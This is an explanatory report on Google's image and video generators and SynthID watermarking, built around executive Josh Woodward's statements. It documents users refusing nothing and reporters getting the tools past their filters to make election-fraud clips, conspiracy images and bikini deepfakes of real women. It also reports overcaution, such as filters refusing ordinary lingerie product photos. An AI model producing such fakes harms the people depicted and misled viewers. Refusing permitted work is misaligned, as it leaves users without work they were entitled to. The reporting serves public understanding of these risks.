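# Josh Woodward on Google's AI image and video tools: Nano Banana, Veo, Flow and SynthID

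## Who is Josh Woodward, and what are Veo, Flow, Nano Banana and SynthID?

Josh Woodward is the Google vice president in charge of Google Labs, which develops experimental AI products, and the Gemini app, Google's consumer chatbot. Through Labs and the app, Google released several tools in 2025 and 2026 that generate or edit images and video: the video model Veo 3, the filmmaking tool Flow, the image model Nano Banana and its successors, and the video model Gemini Omni. Their output can pass for camera footage, so they are useful for making deepfakes, which are generated or altered media that falsely show a person or event as real. Google marks the output in several ways, chiefly with SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can detect.

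### Woodward's role

Woodward took over the Gemini app in April 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks*, reported from internal memos that he would replace Sissie Hsiao, who had led the chatbot since it was called Bard. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the research division Google DeepMind, told staff that Woodward would also remain head of Labs, where he had overseen the launch of NotebookLM, a tool that turns a user's documents into a podcast-like conversation between two AI hosts. Google's author page *Josh Woodward* gives his title as "VP, Google Labs & Google Gemini" and credits him with helping to create Chromebooks. In November 2026 he was still announcing Gemini app features, including free access to Tasks in six countries (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). His title does not include AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers.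 Its head of product, Logan Kilpatrick, confirmed that the AI Studio team would work under Google DeepMind, according to Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google's DeepMind for faster progress*.

Google DeepMind builds the models, and its *Gemini Omni* page lists Omni, Nano Banana and Veo as its own. It also developed SynthID. *SynthID-Image*, by the DeepMind researchers Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), describes a system that watermarks all of Google's AI-generated imagery. Flow is a Google Labs product. The likely split is that DeepMind decides what a model can do and how the invisible watermark works, while Woodward's teams decide what users see on the screen, such as which features the app and Flow offer and to which subscribers.

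That split is an inference, and the boundary is unclear. In *The AI opportunity* (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the Gemini app team would move into Google DeepMind under Hassabis, partly so that new models would reach the app faster. So when Woodward took over the app six months later, its team was inside the division that builds the models. That arrangement may have changed since, as Pichai and Hassabis announced changes to DeepMind's teams in August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). The launch post for Flow carries the names of three directors, one each from DeepMind, Labs and Google's Creative Lab. A Google decision about a watermark or a content rule is therefore not necessarily Woodward's.

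### The tools and when they came out

Veo turns a written description into a video clip. Google released Veo 3 and Flow, an editing tool built around the model, on May 20, 2025. Veo 3's main new feature, according to *Meet Flow* (Hume, Carey and Iljic, 2025), was native audio, which means the model generates background sounds and characters' dialogue as part of the clip. In Flow, a user creates a character or object once, from an uploaded picture or with Google's image model Imagen, and then reuses it across clips. A function called Scenebuilder extends a shot or moves on to the next one with the same characters. Flow grew out of VideoFX, a Google Labs experiment from the year before. At first, Google offered Flow only to paying subscribers in the United States. The Google AI Pro plan included 100 generations a month, and the more expensive Ultra plan added higher limits and early access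 to Veo 3 with sound.

Nano Banana makes and edits still images. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, the first version, officially named Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, came out in late August 2025, and Nano Banana Pro, based on the larger Gemini 3 Pro, followed in November. Google released Nano Banana 2 on February 26, 2026. It can keep up to five characters recognizable and preserve the details of up to 14 objects across a series of pictures, according to Raisinghani (2026) in *Nano Banana 2*. It also writes legible text inside images, looks up real subjects through web search, and produces images at up to 4K resolution. Google made it the default image model in the Gemini app and Flow, and kept Pro available to paying subscribers for specialized work.

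Gemini Omni brought the same kind of editing to video. Google introduced it on May 19, 2026 at its I/O developer conference and began releasing the first model, Omni Flash, that day in the Gemini app and Flow, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). It accepts any combination of text, images, audio and video. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* shows how a user can film an ordinary scene, ask for a change in plain language, and then ask for further changes to the result. Users can change the background, the camera angle or what the people in the footage do. Omni has since taken Veo's place in the Gemini app, where Google describes version 1.1, which makes ten-second clips, as the replacement for Veo 3.1. On November 5, 2026, Nangia announced 15-second clips at a 30% lower price in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). The new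 version is also meant to produce more natural speech and steadier visuals, according to Oberoi's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). At first, only Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app, though people without a subscription could try some of it in Flow and Google Vids.

### Why sound and a steady face matter

A silent fake clip of a politician can show a gesture or a meeting, but to fake a statement, the forger has to add a caption or find a matching voice elsewhere. A clip with speech already includes the words, in what sounds like the politician's own voice. Adding speech can also expose the forgery, because people quickly notice when lips and words are out of step, but a model that generates picture and sound together can remove that clue.

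Keeping a face consistent across shots also helps forgers. If the face changes a little from one shot to the next, a fake has to be a single short clip. If it stays the same, a forger can show a fake event from several angles and cut the clips together like news coverage, so that each clip seems to confirm the others. Filmmakers use the same feature to keep a lead actor recognizable, so Google cannot simply leave it out.

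Google has been more careful with voices than with pictures. When it launched Omni, it held back speech editing for existing videos, saying it was still testing how to offer this responsibly. It did allow avatars, which are digital versions of users that look and sound like them. Nicole Brichtova, a director of product management at Google DeepMind, explained in eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts* that users must record themselves speaking a series of numbers before making an avatar. This makes it harder to build an avatar of somebody else from a photograph and an old voice clip. However, the safeguard covers only the avatar feature, and Omni also accepts ordinary images of characters as references.

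### Visible watermarks and C2PA metadata

The simplest mark is a visible watermark, such as the Gemini sparkle or the word "Veo" in a corner, which the software draws over the finished picture or video. Anyone who knows the mark can recognize it without a tool, even while scrolling past. Anyone can also crop it off, or paint over it with the kind of editing software that Google now offers. Gowal and colleagues call visible watermarks ineffective in the age of deep learning. That is fair when the concern is a determined forger, but less fair in the ordinary case, where someone reposts a clip unaltered and the corner mark is the only warning most viewers will get.

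C2PA metadata is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the standard. "Provenance" here means where a file came from and what has happened to it since. The tool that generates a file adds a record of how it was made and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Editing programs that support the standard can add their own signed entries. A viewer's software later checks the signatures and displays the history, and the check fails if someone has tampered with the record. C2PA metadata holds more detail than the other marks. Raisinghani describes pairing C2PA with SynthID as a way to show "not just if AI was used, but how."

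The weakness is that the record is stored alongside the pixels rather than in them, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. Gowal and colleagues note that metadata is often lost by accident and is trivial to remove on purpose. You can learn almost nothing from a missing record, because it may have been removed and most files never had one.

### How SynthID works

SynthID places its signal in the pixels of a picture, so copies of the picture carry it too. DeepMind announced the image version in August 2023, and by October 2025 Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames.

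After the generating model finishes a picture, a neural network called the encoder adds a pattern by slightly changing the pixel values, which leaves the picture almost identical. For video, the encoder marks the frames. A second network, the decoder, can later compute a score for how strongly the pattern is present in an image, without needing the original picture or the prompt.

Engineers train the two networks together. Write *x* for an image, *f* for the encoder, *g* for the decoder, and *τ* for some everyday alteration such as cropping or compression. Training looks for the *f* and *g* that minimize the average of

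ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*.

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalizes the decoder for missing the watermark in a marked image after the alteration, and the second for finding one in an unmarked image. The final condition caps the perceptible difference *d* between the original and the marked version at a small *ε*. The two networks learn a pattern that the decoder can still find after the alterations and that people do not see.

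Choosing the size of *ε* is difficult because a stronger pattern survives more editing and can carry more information, but people start to notice it. Gowal and colleagues found automatic measures of image quality too unreliable to settle the matter, so they relied heavily on human judges. In their internal tests, team members saw the original and the marked version side by side and had to pick out the marked one. The researchers aimed for a success rate within ten points of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Black-and-white photographs, logos and nearly uniform images are the hardest cases. To check that the signal lasts, the researchers used 30 basic alterations, including small rotations, flips, photo filters and overlaid text.

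The watermark can also carry a short hidden message called the payload. In SynthID-O, the variant that DeepMind offers to outside partners, the payload is 136 bits long in a 512-by-512-pixel image. It can distinguish one generating model or customer from another, so a single watermarking system can serve many models and customers.

DeepMind chose to add the watermark after an image is generated rather than build it into each image model. This reduces image quality somewhat and takes extra computing time, but one encoder works for every present and future model, and nobody has to run a separate detector for each. Gowal and colleagues note that such a watermark is also easier to update or to turn on and off. Updates mostly concern the decoder, because Google has to keep recognizing marked images already in circulation and so cannot freely change the pattern that an earlier encoder used.

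### What a positive and a negative result mean

Gowal and colleagues describe a way to set thresholds for the decoder's score using a calibration set, a collection of images that the researchers already know to be marked or unmarked. A new image tests positive if it scores higher than nearly all the unmarked ones, and negative if it scores lower than nearly all the marked ones. If these comparisons don't settle the question, the system can abstain.

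The first comparison yields a *p*-value, which is one plus the number of unmarked calibration images that score at least as high as the new image, divided by one plus the total number of those calibration images. With 999 of them, a new image that outscores them all gets a *p*-value of 1/1000, or 0.001. If the calibration images resemble the ones people submit, reporting a watermark only when the *p*-value is 0.001 or lower will wrongly flag at most about one unmarked image in a thousand. The researchers used that rate, 0.1%, to compare SynthID-O with rival systems. At that rate, a service that checked a million genuine photographs could still raise about a thousand false alarms.

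A positive result means that a tool from Google or one of its partners very probably generated or edited the image and passed it through a SynthID encoder. It does not mean the image is deceptive. If someone restores a grandparent's portrait with Nano Banana, for example, the new file carries the watermark even though it shows a real person. An attacker could also forge a watermark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. To make this harder, DeepMind trains the encoder so that the pattern depends on the picture, and a pattern copied from one image should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also explored keeping a database of compact fingerprints of generated images, so that a suspect file would have to match an entry there as well as carry the right payload.

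A negative result is much weaker evidence. The image may have come from a camera, from a generator that does not use SynthID, or from a Google tool followed by enough editing to destroy the signal. Google may also have left it unmarked on purpose, an option the researchers describe for nearly uniform images, which are hard to mark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues distinguish establishing provenance from detecting AI-generated content in general, and SynthID does only the former. Failing to find a SynthID watermark is therefore evidence that a picture is real only if there is a separate reason to think a fake would have been made with a Google tool.

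## What has Woodward said about realistic generated media?

Woodward has mostly described realistic generated media as a creative opportunity. He discussed it most in March 2025, a month before he took over the Gemini app, and predicted then that questions of truth would become more important. His later statements about Veo 3, Nano Banana and Gemini Omni are largely product news.

### The Sequoia interview, March 2025

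In the transcript of a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *How Google Labs is Pushing the Frontier of AI Applications*, Woodward says that generated video has gone from "almost possible to possible." Google's video model at the time was Veo 2. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, the hosts, Sonya Huang and Ravi Gupta, are investors, and Woodward aimed some of his answers at people starting companies. Filmmakers who work with AI speak of a "cherry pick rate," the number of times they must run a model to get a clip worth keeping. Woodward said that with Veo this number was coming down to one.

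Huang asked which problems in AI video were still unsolved. Woodward thought the physics was close enough, saw "very huge progress" in photorealistic quality, and considered cuts and camera control nearly solved. In his view, the remaining problems were the cost of running the models and the design of applications around them. Veo 2 needed hundreds of computers, and he called an eight-second clip "obscenely expensive." But by his count, the cost of text models had fallen 97-fold in a year, and he was planning for a time when people would casually generate five clips at once. He didn't mention any risks or safeguards here, but Huang's question was about engineering.

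He also explained his team's phrase "lower the bar and raise the ceiling," which means letting people make things that used to take too much money, time or skill, and letting professionals do better work than before. For video, he imagined an "AI camera" that would keep characters and scenes consistent, so that a filmmaker could turn a red sweater blue throughout a two-hour film. He later applied the phrase to programming too, so it is a general rule for his products rather than a position on realistic video, and it covers neither risks nor safeguards.

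Huang then asked whether people would still watch Hollywood-style films, only made more cheaply, or whether a model would generate something for each viewer. Woodward expected entertainment to become more "steerable," with viewers changing where a story goes. He also expected much stronger personalization than YouTube or TikTok offers, with a lot of material generated on the spot. YouTube had depended on a class of creators, and he thought a class of curators might follow, who would choose material and work with a model to make more. Anyone could remix a video by tapping a button or describing a change. He said perhaps 90 or 95 percent of people now only watch, and he wasn't sure whether this would change.

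He then imagined a "join" button next to play and pause, and human-like characters that combine lip reanimation with voice cloning. Forgers can use both techniques too, but Woodward mentioned them only as parts of interactive entertainment, and again named no risks or safeguards.

Woodward came closer to addressing the problem when Gupta asked what deserved more attention in AI. He mentioned taste, because he expected a certain amount of "AI slop," and then "veracity and truth" and the question of "what is real." He said these would become "way more important than they already are today." He described the risk in general terms and did not propose a safeguard or say who should provide one.

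Woodward's remark that change can come "for good or bad" was part of his advice to founders, which he gave at the end of the interview when Huang asked for any other contrarian opinions. He said the tools they were building could shape later generations, so they should think about the values they built into their companies. He asked whether they wanted to replace people or "amplify human creativity." He said he was on the side of amplifying, and video was the example that came to his mind. Changes that begin in Silicon Valley often last for generations, he said, so he urged listeners to put the technology to good use and "think about the consequences downstream."

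The only harm Woodward had specified was that AI might push people out of work, although out of context his remark sounds like a warning about fake video. His safeguard was founders' good judgment. The choice between replacing people and amplifying them doesn't help much with deepfakes, because someone who fakes a video of a neighbor is also using AI to amplify their own creativity.

Woodward was much more specific about Mariner, an experimental Google agent that operates a web browser for its user. He described crude rules that stop it from buying things or agreeing to terms of service, and said people would want finer ones, such as a five-dollar spending limit. So he was willing to discuss safeguards in front of investors. He may have been more specific about Mariner because its mistakes hurt its user, who will complain or leave, while a deepfake mostly hurts somebody else.

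### Veo 3 and Flow, May 2025

Two months later, Woodward helped present Google's new products at I/O. In his keynote, he described the aim of making Gemini the most personal, proactive and powerful AI assistant. Google's launch post, *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*, ends with the same words. *Google I/O 2025*, a roundup, credits the post to him.

The post presents realism as a selling point throughout. It recommends the image model Imagen 4 for presentations, social media graphics and invitations, and promises "lifelike detail." It also calls Veo 3 the world's first video model with native support for sound. It mentions no dangers from realistic media and no safeguards. This omission is weak evidence about Woodward's own views because the post advertises a long list of products, but anyone who learned about Veo 3 from it would have read only about the benefits.

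At first, Google reduced the skill needed to generate images and video more than the cost. Everyone could try Imagen 4 in the Gemini app, but Veo 3 was available there only to American subscribers to the Ultra plan, which cost $249.99 a month. Li (2025) reported in *Nano Banana responsible for 10+ million first-time Gemini app users* that by early September, Google Photos was introducing Veo 3 to let all its users turn photos into video, with larger allowances for subscribers.

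Woodward's colleagues appealed to artists more explicitly than he did. Hume and colleagues described Flow as "built by and for creatives." In *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* (2025), Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, presented the new models as a way to empower artists and help everyone express themselves. Woodward had expressed similar hopes to Sequoia, where he spoke of bringing in a visiting filmmaker.

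In October, Woodward demonstrated Flow TV, a showcase of generated clips, on a podcast. His team had shipped it in 86 days, according to *The Google VP on Gemini and NotebookLM Reveals All* (Yang, 2025). Woodward said that his teams put "a huge premium" on getting an idea into people's hands quickly to find out whether anyone wants it. He also told them to visit coffee shops and campuses and watch people's eyes as they used a product. Both practices test whether a product is useful, and he didn't present either as a safeguard against misuse.

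### Nano Banana, September to December 2025

In his posts on X about Nano Banana, Woodward wrote mainly about how many people were using it. On September 4, nine days after the launch, he announced that users had edited more than 200 million images and that over 10 million people were new to the Gemini app. In the same post, reproduced in Android Central's *Google says 'Nano Banana' drove in over 10 million new users*, he added that Google's AI chips were "red hot" and that the pagers of the engineers who keep its services running were "howling." About a week later, the totals had reached 500 million images and 23 million new users.

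The craze behind these numbers was fairly harmless. People uploaded photographs of themselves or their pets, and the model turned them into toy figurines standing on a desk beside their packaging, which nobody is likely to mistake for evidence of a real event. A reviewer in *Here's why usage of Gemini's Nano Banana image editor is growing* liked the results because, unlike those of many other AI editors, they still looked like the person in the photo.

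On September 11, Woodward wrote that "India has found" the editor, and later that Google would have to impose "temporary limits." The limits were meant to manage demand, which he called "a full-on stampede," and he praised his team for keeping the system running. He didn't mention in these posts any risk to people in the pictures or to those who might see them.

Google (2025) put the worldwide total at well over 500 million images on September 12, and on October 2 the company reported more than 5 billion creations since late August (Marini, 2025, in *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images*). At that volume, a safeguard that works nearly all the time may not be enough. If, hypothetically, one creation in 100,000 were a harmful fake, there would be 50,000 of them.

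The Gemini app grew quickly over the same period. It had 350 million monthly users in March 2025 and 450 million in July, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 650 million with its third-quarter results, according to Fortune (2025). The app gained twice as many users in roughly the three months after July as in the four months before. Nano Banana came out only in late August, so it cannot explain all of that growth, but judging by Woodward's own counts, it seems to have contributed a good deal.

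He discussed the effect with Business Insider after the 650 million figure came out. In the extracts published as Briefly's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit*, he describes "a very big demographic shift," with "huge growth" among people aged 18 to 34 and a larger share of women. Many who came for the image editor had begun using Gemini for other tasks, which suggests why Google would want more features like it. He traced the figurine craze to an influencer in Thailand, after which it spread to Vietnam and Indonesia. He mentions no risks or safeguards in the extracts.

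Realistic media did not come up in *Josh Woodward on Google's AI Revolution*, a written interview from late in the year with Greg Thomas, who had coached Woodward in a Google leadership program. Woodward again talked about access, saying that one of AI's biggest effects so far was that it "helps lower the barriers for anyone to learn, build, and create." He believed that assistants like Gemini could raise society's productivity and creativity 10- to 100-fold. He described "the biggest risk" in early-stage work as making something that no one wants. He also described a safeguard for AI agents, saying that Gemini 3 pauses for the user's input at critical steps.

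### Gemini Omni, 2026

By 2026, much of the "AI camera" that Woodward had imagined was on sale. The Next Web reported that Google promotes Gemini Omni as keeping a scene consistent across revisions, where earlier models tended to lose track of a character or setting.

Around that year's I/O, Woodward gave an interview to the YouTube channel Silicon Valley Girl. Video Highlight's *Head of Gemini* summarizes it without quoting him, so his exact words may have been more careful. According to the summary, he calls Omni a pivotal development in how Google's products handle input and output, and says one reason to choose Gemini over its competitors is that people can make documents, images, videos and songs in one place. The summary also mentions preparing children for the future by teaching them to think creatively and to question technology's role in their lives. That could help a child who comes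 across a fake video, but the summary doesn't make that connection or list any risk or safeguard specific to Omni. The audience for these tools was still growing, and the title of Dinis Guarda's 2026 podcast with Woodward gives the Gemini community as 950 million monthly users.

### The case for wide access, and its limits

Woodward's enthusiasm for access predates generative AI. Google's biography of him connects his earlier work on Chromebooks and the Next Billion Users program with making technology "more accessible to everyone." Access is also a serious argument for AI video. Studios have long been able to show almost anything convincingly on screen, but teachers and first-time directors have not. His team built a prototype that let a class experience a moon landing from inside the lunar module, which few schools could afford to film. He also told Thomas that typing is harder in many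 languages, and that pictures and speech are more accessible to much of the world. If Google held back realistic tools, well-funded propagandists could still hire people to make fakes, and ordinary users would lose the benefits.

This argument is more convincing as a case against keeping the tools for a few professionals than as a case for releasing them with few restrictions. Forging a video used to take time and skill, and a tool that makes video easier for the teacher to produce also makes it easier to forge. The benefits go mainly to people who choose to use the tool, while someone who appears in a fake never agreed to take part. Woodward's favorite test of a product, watching the user's eyes, cannot detect that kind of harm because the person in the fake is not the one being watched.

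Competition makes it harder to slow down. In December 2025, Fortune described a "code red" at OpenAI over Google's progress, when ChatGPT still had more than 800 million users a week. CNBC's profile of Woodward, published the same month, described his task as competing quickly without enabling harm. Delaying a launch for more safety testing could let a rival release a similar feature first, and Google had just seen with Nano Banana how many users such a feature can attract. Colleagues have described Woodward as taking social concerns seriously, but their accounts don't establish how he weighed those concerns against speed in any particular launch.

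## How did Woodward and Google answer criticism over deepfakes and harmful images?

Google has answered most criticism of its image and video tools through unnamed spokespeople, who usually pointed to the company's written rules or to SynthID. Woodward is not known to have replied directly to any of the reports described below. Google withdrew one feature that had drawn complaints, an image generator in Google Earth, and kept the other tools running.

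### TIME's test of Veo 3

In June 2025, soon after the release of Veo 3, reporters tested whether it would produce footage of inflammatory events that never happened. TIME's *Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025) describes clips in which a mob in Pakistan burns down a Hindu temple, scientists in China handle a bat in a laboratory, and Houthi rebels seize an American flag. Another clip, which Veo 3 titled "Election Fraud Video," shows a man wearing a rainbow badge pulling envelopes from a ballot box and feeding them into a shredder.

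Days after Veo 3 came out, a car drove into a crowd in Liverpool, England, injuring more than 70 people. Police quickly announced that the driver was white, because false rumors about a knife attacker's origins had set off riots the summer before. TIME then used Veo 3 to make a similar scene, in which a Black driver gets out of a crashed car surrounded by police.

The filters blocked many requests involving migrants or violence, and generally blocked recognizable public figures such as Donald Trump and Elon Musk. TIME could not generate a clip of Anthony Fauci, the former US government scientist, calling COVID a hoax. Veo 3 also rejected a request for a fictional hurricane on the grounds that viewers might believe it and panic. Yet a reviewer in *Google's Veo 3 AI video generator is a slop monger's dream* got it to show the Space Needle burning and, using the reviewer's own photograph, Mount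 Rainier erupting. The reviewer could not get Veo 3 to make a person in a photo say specific words.

These results suggest that Google protected identifiable people better than it protected groups or places. The driver in the Liverpool clip was not an identifiable person, so a limit on depicting real people could not block the clip. But a viewer who had just read about the crash would have recognized the event it seemed to show.

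A Google spokesperson replied that the company was committed to responsible development and had "clear policies to protect users from harm." The spokesperson also said that every Veo 3 video carried SynthID. The website for checking for SynthID did not open to everyone until October 7, 2026, as Novak (2026) reported in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*. After TIME asked about the clips, Google also said it would add a small visible watermark. The spokesperson's published reply did not explain why the filters had let these scenes through.

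Google had made a more substantial argument in the technical paper it released with Veo 3. According to TIME, the paper played down the risk of misinformation because the model wrote text badly, made small errors that revealed its videos as fake, and favored cinematic footage with frequent cuts and dramatic angles. The argument had some merit in May 2025, as all of TIME's main examples contained noticeable mistakes. However, several experts told TIME that such clips could still fuel unrest if someone posted them with a misleading caption during breaking news.

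The point about cuts is even weaker, because television news is full of them. Henk van Ess, an internet researcher, took 28 minutes to make a fake news report by editing together short Veo 3 clips. The report was about a town that planned to replace a school with a yacht manufacturer. Other people had already posted fake broadcasts in the model's first week, including one in which an anchor announced the death of J.K. Rowling. eWeek's *Google's Veo 3 AI Video Generator* (2025) describes a similar clip that Alejandra Caraballo of Harvard Law made about a living US official.

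TIME showed what Veo 3 could make, but not how often its filters failed or whether the clips would have fooled many people. Veo's critics emphasized different remedies. Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that the only effective one was to restrict access to such models and legally require them to meet safety standards. Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, wanted better ways to tell real from generated footage, and acknowledged that the technology could help people make their own films or rehearse stressful situations. Restricting Veo alone would leave forgers free to use other generators, so Smakman's remedy depends on rules that cover the whole industry.

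### False claims and stereotypes in Nano Banana Pro

Google released Nano Banana Pro on November 20, 2025, and reporters found its limits on false images looser than those TIME had encountered in Veo 3. The Verge's *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* shows a generated image of a second gunman at the scene of John F. Kennedy's assassination. The Verge also got the tool to produce pictures of the White House on fire and of Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers, and encountered few filters.

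Two weeks later, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested the model on 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, reported that the model produced an image supporting every claim. Because NewsGuard asked only for images of claims it knew to be false, the test doesn't measure how often the model misleads people who ask for something else. But it does show that a person who already had a false story would have had little trouble illustrating it.

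The Guardian reported in December 2025 that Nano Banana Pro generated pictures of white women surrounded by Black children, a "white savior" stereotype, from innocent prompts about aid in Africa. A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that some prompts can challenge the tool's guardrails and that the company keeps refining its safeguards.

That reply doesn't fit the complaint very well. Guardrails are meant to block harmful requests, which this wasn't. The model added the stereotype when it filled in details the prompt left open, probably because its training pictures contained the same pattern. Blocking the prompt would only deprive charities and teachers of a picture. To fix the problem, Google would have to change what the model adds by default.

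### The withdrawal from Google Earth

Google went furthest in response to criticism in the summer of 2026, when it discontinued a Google Earth feature a day after its rollout. The feature, announced on July 30, let people use Nano Banana 2 to place generated scenes over real satellite, aerial and 3D imagery. Google intended it for planning concepts and historical reconstructions. *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) reports that users quickly made fake images of disasters, military sites, including a nuclear plant in Iran, and refugees near the border between Mexico and the United States.

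Google first responded in a post on X that anyone unsure about an image could use the Gemini app or Google Lens to check it for SynthID. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* objected that researchers had quickly disproved this, and that the response left ordinary viewers to investigate complicated fakes themselves. The second objection would hold even if the check worked perfectly, since few people stop to test a picture they see while scrolling.

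On July 31, Google withdrew Gemini image generation from Google Earth. In a statement from its official news account, it acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world" (Schenck, 2026, *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*). Google said that professionals had put the feature to good use, but that circulating screenshots appeared to break its policies. It planned to bring the feature back with stronger guardrails. A spokesperson later repeated part of the statement to Fortune. Woodward's title does not mention Google Earth.

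Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, credited Google with making the fakes detectable but told Fortune that this was not a full solution. In her team's research, ordinary disclaimers often failed to stop people from following false advice from chatbots. Those experiments concerned text, so they offer only limited evidence about images.

Van Ess wrote that once everyone knows such a tool exists, an official can dismiss a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI. Watermarking the fakes can't solve this problem. TIME had found an example the year before. In a post on X with 2.4 million views, a user accused a journalist of sharing an AI-generated video of an aid site in Gaza. A BBC journalist later confirmed that the video was authentic.

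### Sexualized images of real women

The most direct harm to individuals came to light in December 2025, when WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* described a Reddit thread where people traded advice on getting Gemini to produce images of women in revealing clothes. Many of the pictures showed women who did not exist, but one user had posted a photograph of a real woman in a sari, and another had replied with a deepfake that put her in a bikini. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED reported them, and banned the forum.

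*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that WIRED also ran its own limited tests and found that the chatbots could still turn photos of fully clothed women into such images. The tests support Reddit users' accounts of the abuse but don't show how common it was.

Here too a spokesperson replied for Google, saying the company has clear policies against using its tools to generate "sexually explicit content" and continually updates the tools to reflect those policies. That wording left unclear whether the policies cover bikini pictures, which many people would not call sexually explicit. Such an image is abusive because the woman never agreed to it. OpenAI, whose chatbot WIRED had also tested, addressed consent directly. Its spokesperson said the company had loosened some limits on adult bodies in nonsexual settings, but that its rules prohibit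 altering another person's likeness without permission.

In February 2026, Google introduced a simpler way for people to request the removal of explicit images of themselves from Search (Wong, 2026, *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search*). This can make an existing picture harder to find, but it doesn't stop Gemini from making another.

### What Google's rules forbid and how it enforces them

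Google's written rules are broader than the spokesperson's answer. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* was updated on December 17, 2024, five months before Veo 3 came out. The policy bans content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation, and it has separate bans on sexually explicit material and on intimate imagery made without consent. It also forbids harassment and the use of someone's personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. When Google announced the update in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, it said it was making the ban on non-consensual intimate imagery explicit but adding no new rules.

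The policy prohibits fraud and impersonating anyone, living or dead, without disclosing it. Users may not spread misleading claims about elections or government, or claim that a human alone made something a model generated. Most of these bans apply only when the user acts "in order to deceive." Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit is large enough.

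The condition about intent is reasonable, since without it the policy would forbid a political thriller. But it makes the rule hard to apply when someone requests a clip, because a director who needs a scene of ballot shredding and a forger who wants to discredit an election can ask for the same thing. The difference is in the caption they add later, outside Google's tools. Consent is also hard to check, because a photograph does not show whether the woman in it has agreed to let someone edit it.

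Before releasing Veo 3, Google had testers try to provoke harmful output, then added safeguards, including output filters. On Veo's website, it also promises to block harmful requests. After release, automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, such as attempts to use a person's image without consent. Google says on its help page for the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it notifies users when it confirms a violation. If they violate the policy repeatedly, it may restrict their access to its AI products or their whole Google account, and they can appeal. A first offense may therefore bring only a notice, even though a single fake can humiliate someone.

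People who appear in an image or video made or altered with the Gemini app can file a likeness abuse complaint with Google. They must be at least 18, sign in with a personal account, and take a selfie with a check that a live person is in front of the camera. The form then tests the uploaded file and stops the complaint if it finds that Google's AI did not create the file. If Google upholds the complaint, it may block or restrict the creator's account.

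Unlike a removal request, this gives victims a route to the person responsible. But they have to discover the image first and then give Google a scan of their face, and Google says it cannot update them on the investigation. They must also file a separate request to have the image taken down. A 15-year-old whose classmates have made a fake cannot use the form.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Google also hears the opposite complaint, that its tools block too much. In *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user said that Omni had refused to show money lying on a stoop and a yeti talking to a girl on a busy sidewalk. Neither Google nor Woodward is known to have replied.

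A seller of lingerie and sleepwear wrote in *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro* that the tool had saved the business money on photo shoots for months, but then began rejecting ordinary product pictures. Text-only requests also failed if they contained everyday terms for swimwear or nightclothes. In a follow-up titled *Nano Banana Pro*, the seller said the refusals had continued for weeks.

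The model came out in late November 2025 and the seller had used it for months, so the refusals probably began in 2026, after WIRED's article. Google may have tightened its filters in response to reports like that one, but there is no known confirmation. If it did, the seller's requests were refused because other people had abused the model. A catalog picture and a bikini deepfake can look nearly identical, so a filter that checks only the picture has to allow both or block both.

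Nicole Brichtova of Google DeepMind acknowledged the tension in *I Cloned Myself With Gemini's AI Avatar Tool*, telling Rogers that Google tries to prevent harm "in a way where we're not blocking benign things." The two sets of complaints suggest that Google has both allowed harmful content and blocked benign content, sometimes with the same family of models.

### Avatars in Flow

When Google added avatars to Flow in May 2026, it tried to establish consent before anyone generated a video. According to *Google Makes It Easy to Deepfake Yourself*, users have to read numbers aloud and turn their heads so that the phone's camera captures them from every side. The head movements make it hard to pass off a stolen photograph as a live person.

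Elias Roman, a vice president of product management at Google Labs, which Woodward heads, demonstrated the feature. He said it was meant for creators who want to appear in their videos without filming themselves. He generated a lifelike video of himself teasing the Flow team in front of a dumpster fire, then changed the background and the color of his shirt. He said the system reproduces a user's face and voice with "pretty high levels of fidelity." The article quotes him on convenience and quality but not on misuse.

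Google lets adults make videos only with their own avatar. OpenAI's Sora, a video app that has since closed, was more permissive and let users allow other people to generate videos of them. Google's narrower rule avoids cases where someone agrees to appear in a friend's joke and ends up in something degrading.

Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* adds that the account owner must make the recording and must not let minors record themselves. Google may use the data, with help from human reviewers, to verify that a real person is giving permission. Google says it does not train its generative models on the recordings, except to address abuse or harm, and deletes them after three years without use. Users can delete them sooner, which also stops anyone from making new videos with that avatar. Videos the user has already published stay up until the user deletes them.

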